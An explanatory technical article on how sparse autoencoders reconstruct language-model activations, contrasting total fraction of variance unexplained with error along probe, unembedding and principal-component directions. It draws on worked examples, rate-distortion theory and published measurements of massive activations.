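# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error along probe, unembedding and principal directions

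## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the directions people care about

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while predicting the next word. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because the learned directions often correspond to something a person can name.

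An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly. The usual score for an SAE is its reconstruction error averaged over all the directions in which activations vary, but people rarely care about all of those directions equally. Someone using a classifier that flags false statements needs the SAE to preserve the one direction the classifier depends on, and an SAE can have low average error while reconstructing that direction badly.

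### One vector per token

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, keeping one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector a "residual stream". Each layer takes a linear function of the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result to the vector. After twenty layers, the vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything those layers added. It has 768 entries in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). From here on, "activation" means one such vector, for one token at one layer. An SAE normally works on one activation at a time, as in *At the Edge of Understanding*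 (2026).

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual entries of an activation are therefore not special, and interpretability researchers mostly work with directions. A direction is a vector $u$ of length one, and the dot product $u \cdot x = \sum_i u_i x_i$ gives the component of the activation $x$ along it. In two dimensions, the activation $(3, 1)$ has a component of $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$.

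### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model's activations are sums of a few directions, each standing for a concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites findings that don't fit the strong form of this hypothesis, such as circular representations that take up more than one dimension. If the hypothesis is roughly right, a network that has to describe activations with few directions at a time should find the ones the model uses.

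Engels and colleagues write the network as two steps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, takes the dot product of the remainder with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and adds a second constant vector. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the resulting numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the products, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

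Each unit in the middle is a latent, with an activation strength (its entry in $z$) and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Many papers call these units features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" because "feature" can also mean a concept that the language model is thought to represent, and whether latents match those concepts is an open question.

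An SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, but very few of them are active on any one token. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have about 64,000 latents and allow 50 or 100 to be active at a time. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, offers widths from 16,000 to a million latents, with between 10 and 150 active. The average number of active latents per token is called $L_0$.

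The limit is the whole point. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, and a trivial reconstruction teaches nobody anything about the model. There are a few ways to impose the limit. The older method, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, adds a penalty to the training loss:

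$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left term is the squared error, summed over all entries of the vector. The right term is the sum of the activation strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. As a side effect, the penalty pushes every active latent toward zero, including those that should be large.

A TopK SAE avoids this. It keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the others to zero and trains on the squared error alone. Makhzani and Frey proposed this approach in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Lieberum and colleagues use a third variant, JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their size.

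All of these share the squared-error term, which does not include concepts or the next word. McDougall and colleagues finetune a few of their SAEs with an added term for the model's predictions, but an ordinary SAE learns only from activations. If it preserves a concept or output direction, it does so as a by-product of reconstruction.

### The error vector and two ways to score it

Engels and colleagues define the error vector as the original activation minus its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so the error has a direction as well as a length. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation $(3, 1)$ as $(3.4, 0.7)$. The error vector is $(-0.4, 0.3)$, with length 0.5. Along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation and its reconstruction both have a component of 2.6, so the error along that direction is zero. Along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the component changes from 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts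 for the entire error.

The usual score throws this information away. It is the fraction of variance unexplained, here "total FVU", which Delisle and Tan write as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many tokens. The denominator is the total variance of the activations. It is also the error of a lazy "reconstruction" that returns the mean for every token, so a total FVU of 0 means a perfect copy and a total FVU of 1 means no improvement on that constant guess. Values above 1 are possible. Papers often report the complement, variance explained, so a total FVU of 0.05 and "95% of variance explained" are the same result.

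Papers differ slightly in how they compute the ratio. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the mean squared error with the variance of the error in each dimension, summed over dimensions. The two agree when the error averages to zero, but the variance version ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by one fixed number during training, which cancels out of the ratio. Gao and colleagues scale each activation to length one before they compute errors, which doesn't cancel, because it gives a token with a very large activation the same weight as any other.

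Lieberum and colleagues treat FVU as a secondary metric because it doesn't measure how the error affects the model's output. Their primary metric is a version of the splice test. The tester runs the language model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified model. The comparison usually uses cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The effect of the splice is the increase over the unmodified model's cross-entropy.

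Some papers turn this increase into a ratio. *Aligned Training*, a 2026 paper on SAE training, reports "recovered cross-entropy", which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with $H^*$ the loss under the splice, $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model and $H_0$ the loss under a baseline that destroys the activation, commonly by setting it to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust the zero baseline. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model so thoroughly that even a poor SAE recovers most of the difference and gets a high score. In either form the splice test has one thing in common with total FVU: it gives one number for the error vector as a whole.

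### Probe directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a concept. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ (the probe margin) for an activation $x$ and classifies the concept as present if the score is positive. The weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the probe direction.

Truth is a good example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple statements that were indisputably true or false, including a set of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took the model's activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement, where the model seems to gather information about the whole statement, and trained probes to separate the true statements from the false. Along the resulting direction, "The city of Toronto is in Canada" should land on one side and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" on the other.

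Running a probe on an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fair test of the SAE because the researcher already knows that the original activation $x$ contains the information. If the probe works on $x$ but fails on $\hat{x}$, the SAE has dropped or distorted information that people wanted it to keep.

A probe's direction depends on choices the researcher makes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats the truth direction as the normal vector of a plane that separates true from false, and many planes can separate the same points. Marks and Tegmark show that two standard methods can give different directions. Their simplest probe uses the difference between the two class means, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. Logistic regression, the more common method, can find a direction tilted away from this difference if an unrelated feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to truth. Marks and Tegmark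 also use a corrected probe that multiplies the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This enlarges the components along which the data vary least.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on the same task. One of them, a small neural network, has no single direction. What a probe learns also depends on its labels. A probe trained only on plain statements about cities may pick up how closely a city and a country are associated, which no longer matches truth when the statements contain the word "not".

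### Unembedding directions

After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, as the Bau Lab explains in its course notes on transformers. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every dimension of the residual stream. Each row gives one number, the logit of its token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The row for "Paris" is the unembedding direction of "Paris". After the text "The capital of France is", a larger component of the residual vector along that row means a larger logit for "Paris".

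An unembedding direction comes from the model's own weights, so it requires no labels or probe training. At the last layer, an error along the "Paris" row of the unembedding matrix changes the "Paris" logit in proportion, apart from the effect of a normalisation step that rescales the vector just before it is multiplied by the matrix. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so it is usually more useful to measure the error in a difference between logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".

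At a middle layer, a component along the "Paris" row is less tightly linked to the output. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the component can reach the output directly, but later layers also take the altered activation as input and may amplify or cancel the change.

### Principal components

The principal components (PCs) of a set of activations depend only on those activations. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\mathbb{E}[(x - \bar{x})(x - \bar{x})^\top]$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and they are ranked by eigenvalue. PC1 is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later PC is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The activations barely vary along the last PCs. A component's variance share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Delisle and Tan, for instance, compute PC1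 at the middle layer of GPT-2 from the covariance of 50,000 activations.

An activation with 768 dimensions has 768 mutually perpendicular principal components, so the error vector splits into one part along each component, with no overlap and nothing left over. Probe and unembedding directions don't allow this decomposition. There are only as many probe directions as labeled concepts, and two of them may be nearly parallel. GPT-2 has 50,257 unembedding directions, one for each token in its vocabulary, but at most 768 of them can be mutually perpendicular. The rest must overlap with others, so an error along the direction for "Paris" will also appear along the directions for many other tokens.

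A principal component, even the first, need not correspond to any concept, and the variance along a direction is no guide to how much it affects the output. The components also change with the text. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to vary in little besides truth, and true and false statements separate along the top two components. On ordinary web text, activations also vary with topic, language, position and much else, so there's no reason to expect the truth direction to be among the top components.

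An SAE that explains 95% of the variance has a total FVU of 0.05, however the missing 5% is distributed. It could lose 5% of the variance along every direction. It could also reconstruct most directions perfectly but completely lose several hundred low-variance directions that together hold 5% of the variance, including the truth direction. Telling these cases apart requires directional FVU, which is the fraction of variance unexplained along a single direction.

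## How a total error divides among directions

Along a unit vector $v$, the activation has the component $v \cdot x$ and the error vector has the component $v \cdot e$. Directional FVU compares the two:

$$\text{FVU}_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot e)^2]}{\text{Var}(v \cdot x)}$$

FVU along a single direction has the same scale as total FVU, but it exceeds 1 more easily, because when a direction has very little variance, even a small error is large by comparison.

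### The total as a weighted average

Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the principal components, $\lambda_i$ the variance along $u_i$, and $V$ the total variance. Since these are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i (u_i \cdot e)^2$ for the squared length of the error. Now average over tokens, divide by $V$, and multiply and divide each term by $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_i \cdot e)^2]}{V} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{V} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_i \cdot e)^2]}{\lambda_i} = \sum_i w_i \, \text{FVU}_i$$

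Here $w_i = \lambda_i / V$ is the variance share of component $i$. Total FVU is therefore the average of the directional FVUs, weighted by variance share. If activations vary in only two directions, with shares of 98% and 2%, an SAE with a directional FVU of 1% along the first and 80% along the second has a total FVU of 0.98% + 1.6%, or about 2.6%. Delisle and Tan use a two-part version of this identity, separating PC1 from everything perpendicular to it, to measure how much PC1 improves the total score.

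The derivation needs only perpendicular directions, so it works for any full set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and the total variance is the same for all such sets. Every probe or unembedding direction belongs to one of these sets: take it as the first vector and fill in the rest. Its term $w_v \, \text{FVU}_v$ is then one of several terms, none of them negative, that add up to the total FVU. Hence

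$$\text{FVU}_v \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{w_v}$$

If the total FVU is 5%, the directional FVU is at most 5.6% for a direction with 90% of the variance, and at most 4,000% for a direction with 0.125% of the variance. The second bound is useless, because an SAE that ignores the direction completely has a directional FVU of only 100%.

The bound is useful only when the direction's variance share is larger than the total FVU. Shares add up to 100%, so at a total FVU of 5%, at most 19 perpendicular directions can qualify. GPT-2's activations have 768 perpendicular directions, with an average share of 0.13%. To guarantee a directional FVU below 10% along a direction with a 0.125% share, an SAE would have to explain more than 99.9875% of the total variance.

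The worst case is unlikely because it requires the entire error to lie along one low-variance direction. If the error were spread evenly over all 768 directions, a direction of average variance would have a directional FVU of about 5%.

### Losing a concept without moving the score

Suppose that activations have a total variance of 1,000 and that some concept is present on half of the tokens. Along the probe direction, activations have a mean of +1 with the concept and −1 without it, and within each class they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance along this direction is 1 between the classes plus 0.25 within them. The sum, 1.25, is 0.125% of the total. The probe classifies by sign, so it is wrong only when a component lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean, toward the other class. It is therefore correct on 97.7% of tokens.

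Suppose one SAE reproduces the concept component exactly and has a total error of 50 in other directions, so it explains 95.0% of the variance. A second SAE is identical except that it returns the mean, 0, along the probe direction. Its error is 51.25, so it explains 94.875%. On the second SAE's reconstructions every probe margin is zero, so the probe can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%. Training a new probe would help only if other directions also carried information about the concept.

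A difference of 0.125 points is easy to overlook. Delisle and Tan compare SAEs trained with and without an extra penalty. They describe FVU outside PC1 as roughly constant when it changes from 13.94% to 13.87%, which is reasonable for most purposes.

Directional FVU separates the two SAEs perfectly (0% against 100%), but it can miss the loss of a rare concept. If the classes stay the same but the concept occurs on only one token in a thousand, the variance between the classes is about 0.004, against 0.25 within them. An SAE that copied all the variation within the classes, but placed every token with the concept among the tokens without it, would have a directional FVU of 1.6%. The same SAE can therefore have a low FVU along a probe direction on ordinary web text and a very high one on a balanced set of labeled examples.

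### Shrinkage and noise

Two SAEs with the same directional FVU can also differ in how much they damage a probe. Let $s$ be the activation's component along $v$ and $\hat{s}$ the reconstruction's component, both measured from the mean of the original. Fit a straight line that predicts $\hat{s}$ from $s$ over many tokens:

$$\hat{s} = \beta s + n$$

The slope $\beta$ captures shrinkage, and the residual $n$, with variance $\tau^2$, is noise that the original component doesn't account for. The error is $s - \hat{s} = (1-\beta)s - n$. The residuals of a fitted line are uncorrelated with $s$, so the cross term disappears when the error is squared and averaged:

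$$\text{FVU}_v = (1-\beta)^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(v \cdot x)}$$

A constant offset in the reconstruction would add its own square, divided by the variance.

The table applies this to the concept from the example above, with the probe's threshold fixed at zero.

| What happens along the direction | $\beta$ | $\tau^2$ | Directional FVU | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure shrinkage to half | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 97.7% |
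| Pure normal noise | 1 | 0.31 | 25% | 90.9% |
| The same noisy component, multiplied by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 20% | 90.9% |
| Shrinkage and normal noise | 0.75 | 0.23 | 25% | 89.0% |
| Mean returned on a random quarter of tokens | 0.75 | 0.23 | 25% | 85.8% |

Pure shrinkage to half moves the class means to ±0.5 and halves the spread within each class. No margin changes sign, so accuracy stays at 97.7%. Pure noise leaves the means at ±1 and raises the variance within each class from 0.25 to 0.56. This puts the threshold 1.33 standard deviations from each mean, and accuracy falls to about 91%. Even $\beta$ and $\tau^2$ together don't determine accuracy. In the last two rows, an SAE that drops the component on some tokens loses more accuracy than one that distorts it slightly on all of them.

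Shrinkage can harm a probe because it pulls components toward the mean, and the probe's threshold may be somewhere else. If the concept is present on 5% of tokens, the mean lies at −0.9, close to the tokens without it. Shrinkage to half then moves the positive class from +1 to +0.05, just above the threshold. The probe detects only 58% of the tokens with the concept, down from 97.7%, although its overall accuracy is still about 98%. A new threshold would repair this completely, but a language model's later layers take the shrunken component as input without any such correction.

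The third row of the table shows why SAEs usually shrink and add noise at the same time. Once a component is noisy, scaling it down lowers the squared error, even though this doesn't help the probe. Squared-error training therefore leads to a slope below 1 wherever the SAE can't reconstruct a component precisely. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes a related point about whole vectors. It defines a bias measure $\gamma$ such that multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ would minimise the squared error. When $\gamma = 1$, rescaling can't lower the error, but the reconstructions still have a smaller mean squared length than the activations unless they are perfect. A slope below 1 along some direction therefore doesn't prove that training was defective.

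The $L_1$ penalty causes additional shrinkage, which is a defect. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* works through a case with one feature that always has strength $g$ when it occurs. The training loss is the squared error divided by the dimension $d$, plus $c$ times the latent's activation strength. If the latent fires with strength $a$, the loss on that token is $(a-g)^2/d + ca$, which is smallest at

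$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, however often it occurs, and removes features weaker than $cd/2$. The post tests this on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, using $c = 0.002$. If the formula holds exactly, each remaining feature's strength should fall by about 0.5. At every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

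Subtracting a constant removes a small fraction of a strong occurrence of a concept and all of a weak one, so a probe on the reconstruction will miss the weak one. Multiplying by $\beta$ would shrink both by the same fraction.

TopK SAEs don't have this problem. Gao and colleagues froze the set of active latents on each token and re-optimised only their strengths. The strengths rose on average in SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty but not in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced the test. Re-optimising raised strengths in its $L_1$ SAE by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while the average strength in its TopK SAE didn't change. Squared error still fell somewhat in both papers' TopK SAEs, so their strengths were imprecise but not too low overall. If a TopK SAE shrinks a concept direction, the likely causes are that latents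 are missing on some tokens and that scaling down a noisy component generally reduces error.

### Faint directions under a bit budget

The weighted average suggests that squared-error training loses faint directions because the training loss hardly changes when they disappear. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, makes this more precise for an idealised case. It describes the smallest average error possible when the data must be described in a limited number of bits.

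Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, derive how the total error divides among components of normally distributed data. The smallest possible mean squared error for a component with variance $\sigma^2$, described with $R$ bits, is $\sigma^2 2^{-2R}$, so each bit divides the error by four. The first bit removes 75 units of error from a component of variance 100, but only 0.075 from a component of variance 0.1. The total error is therefore smallest when each successive bit, or fraction of a bit, goes to the component with the largest remaining error.

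This procedure brings the large errors down to a common level. Components whose variance is below that level get no bits, and the best reconstruction for them is the mean. Cover and Thomas call the rule reverse "water-filling", with the level as the waterline. For data with several correlated dimensions, the rule applies to the principal components. Four components and a level of 0.5 give:

| Variance | Mean squared error | Directional FVU | Bits |
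|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Total: 111.1 | 1.6 | 1.4% | 6.5 |

The code explains 98.6% of the variance but contains no information about the fourth component. Reaching the same total with a directional FVU of 1.4% along all four components would take 12.2 bits instead of 6.5. The fourth component gets any bits only when the level falls below 0.1, where total FVU is under 0.4%.

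Engineers use the same effect. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) explain in *Analog-to-Digital Compression* that a recorder with a limited bit rate can often sample a signal below the rate needed for perfect recovery and still reach the smallest error possible at that bit rate, because the best code would leave out the weakest frequencies anyway.

A faint concept can still be above the waterline. The concept in the earlier example had a variance of 1.25, and the total error was 50. If more than 40 principal components have a variance above 1.25, the waterline must be below 1.25, because otherwise each of them would contribute at least 1.25 to the error and the total would exceed 50. An ideal code would then preserve some of the concept if it lies along a principal component. How much depends on how the rest of the variance is distributed.

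SAEs differ from this ideal code in several ways, most importantly in having no bit budget. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat SAE training as a rate–distortion problem in which the rate is the average number of active latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of activation strengths instead. When the rate is the number of active latents, each one counts the same whether its strength is 0.1 or 1,000 and however precisely the SAE sets it. One latent can therefore reproduce a very large component almost exactly, while water-filling gives every component above the waterline the same absolute error.

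Activations also aren't normally distributed, and a concept that divides tokens into two clusters is easier to compress than a normal component of the same variance. For data made up of several normal clusters, Wang and Gündüz (2026) prove in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* that transmitting a cluster label and then applying water-filling within the cluster is optimal when the permitted error is small enough. In the example, a label for two equally common classes takes at most one bit and reduces the variance from 1.25 to 0.25, while one bit used on a normal component with the same variance leaves 0.31. An ideal code would therefore reconstruct a cleanly separated concept with less error than the Gaussian calculation implies.

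Real codes also fall short of the theoretical limit, which assumes that the code describes long blocks of data together, whereas an SAE encodes one activation at a time. Cover and Thomas show that when one bit describes a single normal variable, 36% of its variance remains, compared with 25% at the limit.

Evidence from images suggests that the general tendency also holds outside the Gaussian case. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, prove that training a linear autoencoder to reconstruct its input gives the top principal components. Their nonlinear autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones last. But the high-variance directions were less useful for recognising objects. A classifier given only the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy,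 while one given low-variance directions with only 20% of the variance reached 55%. These autoencoders are not sparse, and pixels are not language-model activations, so the result shows only that the directions that matter most for reconstruction can be less useful for a task than those that matter little.

### Rare and faint features under a sparsity budget

A closer model of an SAE treats each activation as a sum of a few features. Suppose that one feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with size $a$, along a direction perpendicular to all the others. If the SAE leaves it out, the squared error rises by $a^2$ on the tokens where it fires, or by $p a^2$ on average. The decoder's constant vector can absorb the feature's mean, which reduces the average increase to $p(1-p)a^2$. The concept in the probe example is a feature with $p = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, since its two class means are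 2 apart. Dropping it therefore adds 1 to the average squared error, which equals the variance between the classes.

Keeping the feature uses up part of the sparsity budget. The exchange rate depends on the kind of SAE:

- A TopK SAE has $k$ slots per token. Giving one to this feature removes $a^2$ of error on that token, and it's worth doing if the weakest feature that currently has a slot is smaller than $a$.
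- With a penalty of $\lambda_0$ for every active latent, as in JumpReLU training, keeping the feature pays if $a^2 > \lambda_0$.
- With an $L_1$ penalty of $\lambda$ and squared error summed over all entries, keeping it pays if $a > \lambda/2$.

Frequency cancels out in all of these, because a rare feature saves little total error but also rarely uses a slot. Only its size when it fires matters. If 50 active latents explain 950 of a total variance of 1,000, each removes 19 units of squared error on average, while the concept in the example would remove only 4. It still gets a slot if the weakest of the 50 removes less than 4.

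Frequency matters again because the SAE has a fixed number of latents. Giving one to a feature that fires with frequency $p$ and size $a$ lowers the average error by about $p a^2$. When a feature of size 10 fires, using a slot for it removes 100 units of error. But if it fires on only one token in 10,000, a latent for it lowers the average error by only 0.01, whereas a latent for a feature of size 3 that fires on 1% of tokens lowers it by 0.09. So the SAE will tend to miss rare features if latents are scarce, and faint ones if slots are scarce. Researchers can test this directly with artificial activations, where they set $p$ and $a$ themselves.

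Mencattini and colleagues prove a simple version of this tradeoff for SAEs in which each latent stands for a single concept, using a model where every feature has size 1. The mean squared error plus the average number of active latents then always equals the average number of active concepts. With 20 concepts that each fire on 3% of tokens, this total is 0.6. An SAE that represents 15 of them has 0.45 active latents on average and an error of 0.15, because each omitted concept adds its probability of firing, 0.03, to the error. The proof also assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that latents combine concepts only in whole units. Mencattini and colleagues say these assumptions are simplifications, not claims about real activations.

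The independence assumption fails most seriously when concepts occur together. Suppose concept A has size 10 and fires on 10% of tokens, while concept B has size 2 and fires on 80% of the tokens with A and nowhere else. An SAE with no slot for B can tilt the decoder direction of A's latent so that it adds 1.6 along B whenever A fires. This removes 80% of the error that dropping B would cause, without using another slot. The directional FVU along B is then 22%, and a probe for B is correct on 98% of all tokens. But the reconstruction contains the same amount of B on every token with A, whether or not B is present, so the probe in effect detects A. Mencattini and colleagues find that optimal SAEs combine concepts in this way if they co-occur often enough.

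Concepts that form a hierarchy produce a related effect called feature absorption. In an example from *Feature Hedging* (2025), a latent that seems to track cities in the USA fails to fire on New York and Detroit. A latent for the specific city fires instead, so one fewer latent is active. This needn't cause error along the direction for US cities, because the New York latent's decoder direction can include that component. A researcher who looked only at the general latent would conclude that the SAE had missed the concept, even when the reconstruction contained it.

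The calculation also takes the set of present features as given, but the encoder has to detect them in a single step from an activation that contains many features, and faint ones are harder to detect. Shrinkage also depends on how often a feature fires, contrary to the prediction in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. When the author let a trained SAE correct its strengths without the penalty, latents that fired more often needed larger corrections. The correlation with log frequency was 0.79, so the one-feature formula is clearly incomplete.

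Finally, gradient descent may never find the best dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, study latents that never fire and so receive no training signal through the encoder. One cause they identify is variance concentrated in a few directions, which keeps most latents from ever entering the top $k$. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component has equal variance removed this cause. They saw this cause mainly in models of proteins and genomes, and they trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

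## Error along high-variance and low-variance principal components

In many language models, a few tokens have activations with norms ten to a hundred times as large as any other token's. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that the first token of every text sample is one of them. Delisle and Tan attribute these "massive activations" to early feed-forward layers. The tokens serve as attention sinks, which attract attention largely regardless of the text's content. Because massive activations all point in nearly the same direction, that direction becomes PC1 and holds most of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 well therefore has a low total FVU almost regardless of its error in other directions.

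Delisle and Tan measured that other error on its own. They call it "content" FVU; here it is FVU outside PC1.

### Almost all the variance and almost none of the error

Their ten models are GPT-2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. For each model, they took middle-layer activations on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. They used two to five random seeds, which set the SAE's initial weights and normally the order of the training data.

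PC1 held 70–99.9% of the variance, but less than 0.3% of the SAEs' error lay along it. Nine of the models gave these results on 200,000 tokens of held-out text:

| Model | Variance share of PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
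| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has by far the lowest total FVU but the highest FVU outside PC1. It explains 99.96% of the variance, but PC1 alone accounts for 99.89%. The SAE misses a third of the remaining 0.11%, which gives the total FVU of 0.037%. The same arithmetic works for the other models because error along PC1 contributes almost nothing to their total FVU. Delisle and Tan put the error outside PC1 at 12–33% of the variance there, close to the range in the table.

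PC1's large share comes mostly from a few tokens. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each passage, PC1's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen it stayed at 99.7%, since massive activations also occur later in the passage. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M it is 10% after the first layer and 93% after the fourth. In Pythia-1.4B it is back down to 11% at the final layer.

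Total FVU therefore depends heavily on which tokens the evaluator includes. In one of Delisle and Tan's experiments, the GPT-2 SAEs had a total FVU of 0.43% over all tokens and 9.4% over tokens of ordinary length. FVU outside PC1 was about 13.6% in both cases.

### Principal components on the same budget

To judge whether 14% or 33% is a lot, Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with two reconstructions built directly from principal components. Each is allowed 64 numbers per token in addition to PC1. Fixed PCA always keeps the 64 components after PC1. Adaptive PCA keeps the 64 with the largest values on each token, so the selection changes from token to token. FVU outside PC1, measured on training tokens, was:

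| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The SAEs have the lowest error in every case, though by a much smaller margin in Qwen. The fixed PCA column also gives an upper bound on the share of variance an SAE can lose in the low-variance components. Fixed PCA loses exactly the variance beyond the 65th component, which in GPT-2 is 54.5% of the variance outside PC1. The SAE loses 14.1%, so even if all of its error lay beyond the 65th component, it would lose only about 26% (14.1/54.5) of the variance there. The corresponding bound is 36% in Llama and 53% in Qwen.

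These SAEs therefore reconstruct more than the top components. But the limit is an average over 703 components in GPT-2, so the last few hundred could still be missing from the reconstruction entirely.

### SAEs that get PC1 wrong

An SAE reconstructs PC1 accurately only if its training data included massive activations. The Qwen-Scope SAEs were trained without activations of extreme length. Delisle and Tan ran them on ordinary text from Qwen3-8B and kept every activation. One SAE from layer 7 had a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than returning the mean for every token. PC1 held 99.7% of the variance at that layer. The weighted average implies that about half the error lay along PC1, so PC1's directional FVU was about 50%. When Delisle and Tan excluded the longest 0.8% of activations, total FVU fell to 24.0% and FVU outside PC1 to 24.7%.

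*Deep Latents, Long Memory* found the same pattern at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, where fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error of the paper's SAEs. Total FVU is therefore a poor guide to how well these SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens, as it is for the Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, even though that SAE's total FVU is good.

Most released SAEs have a smaller gap. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU for 44 released SAEs. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. One of its SAEs for the middle of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has a total FVU of 12.4% but fails to reconstruct 27.4% of the variance outside PC1. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a collection for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

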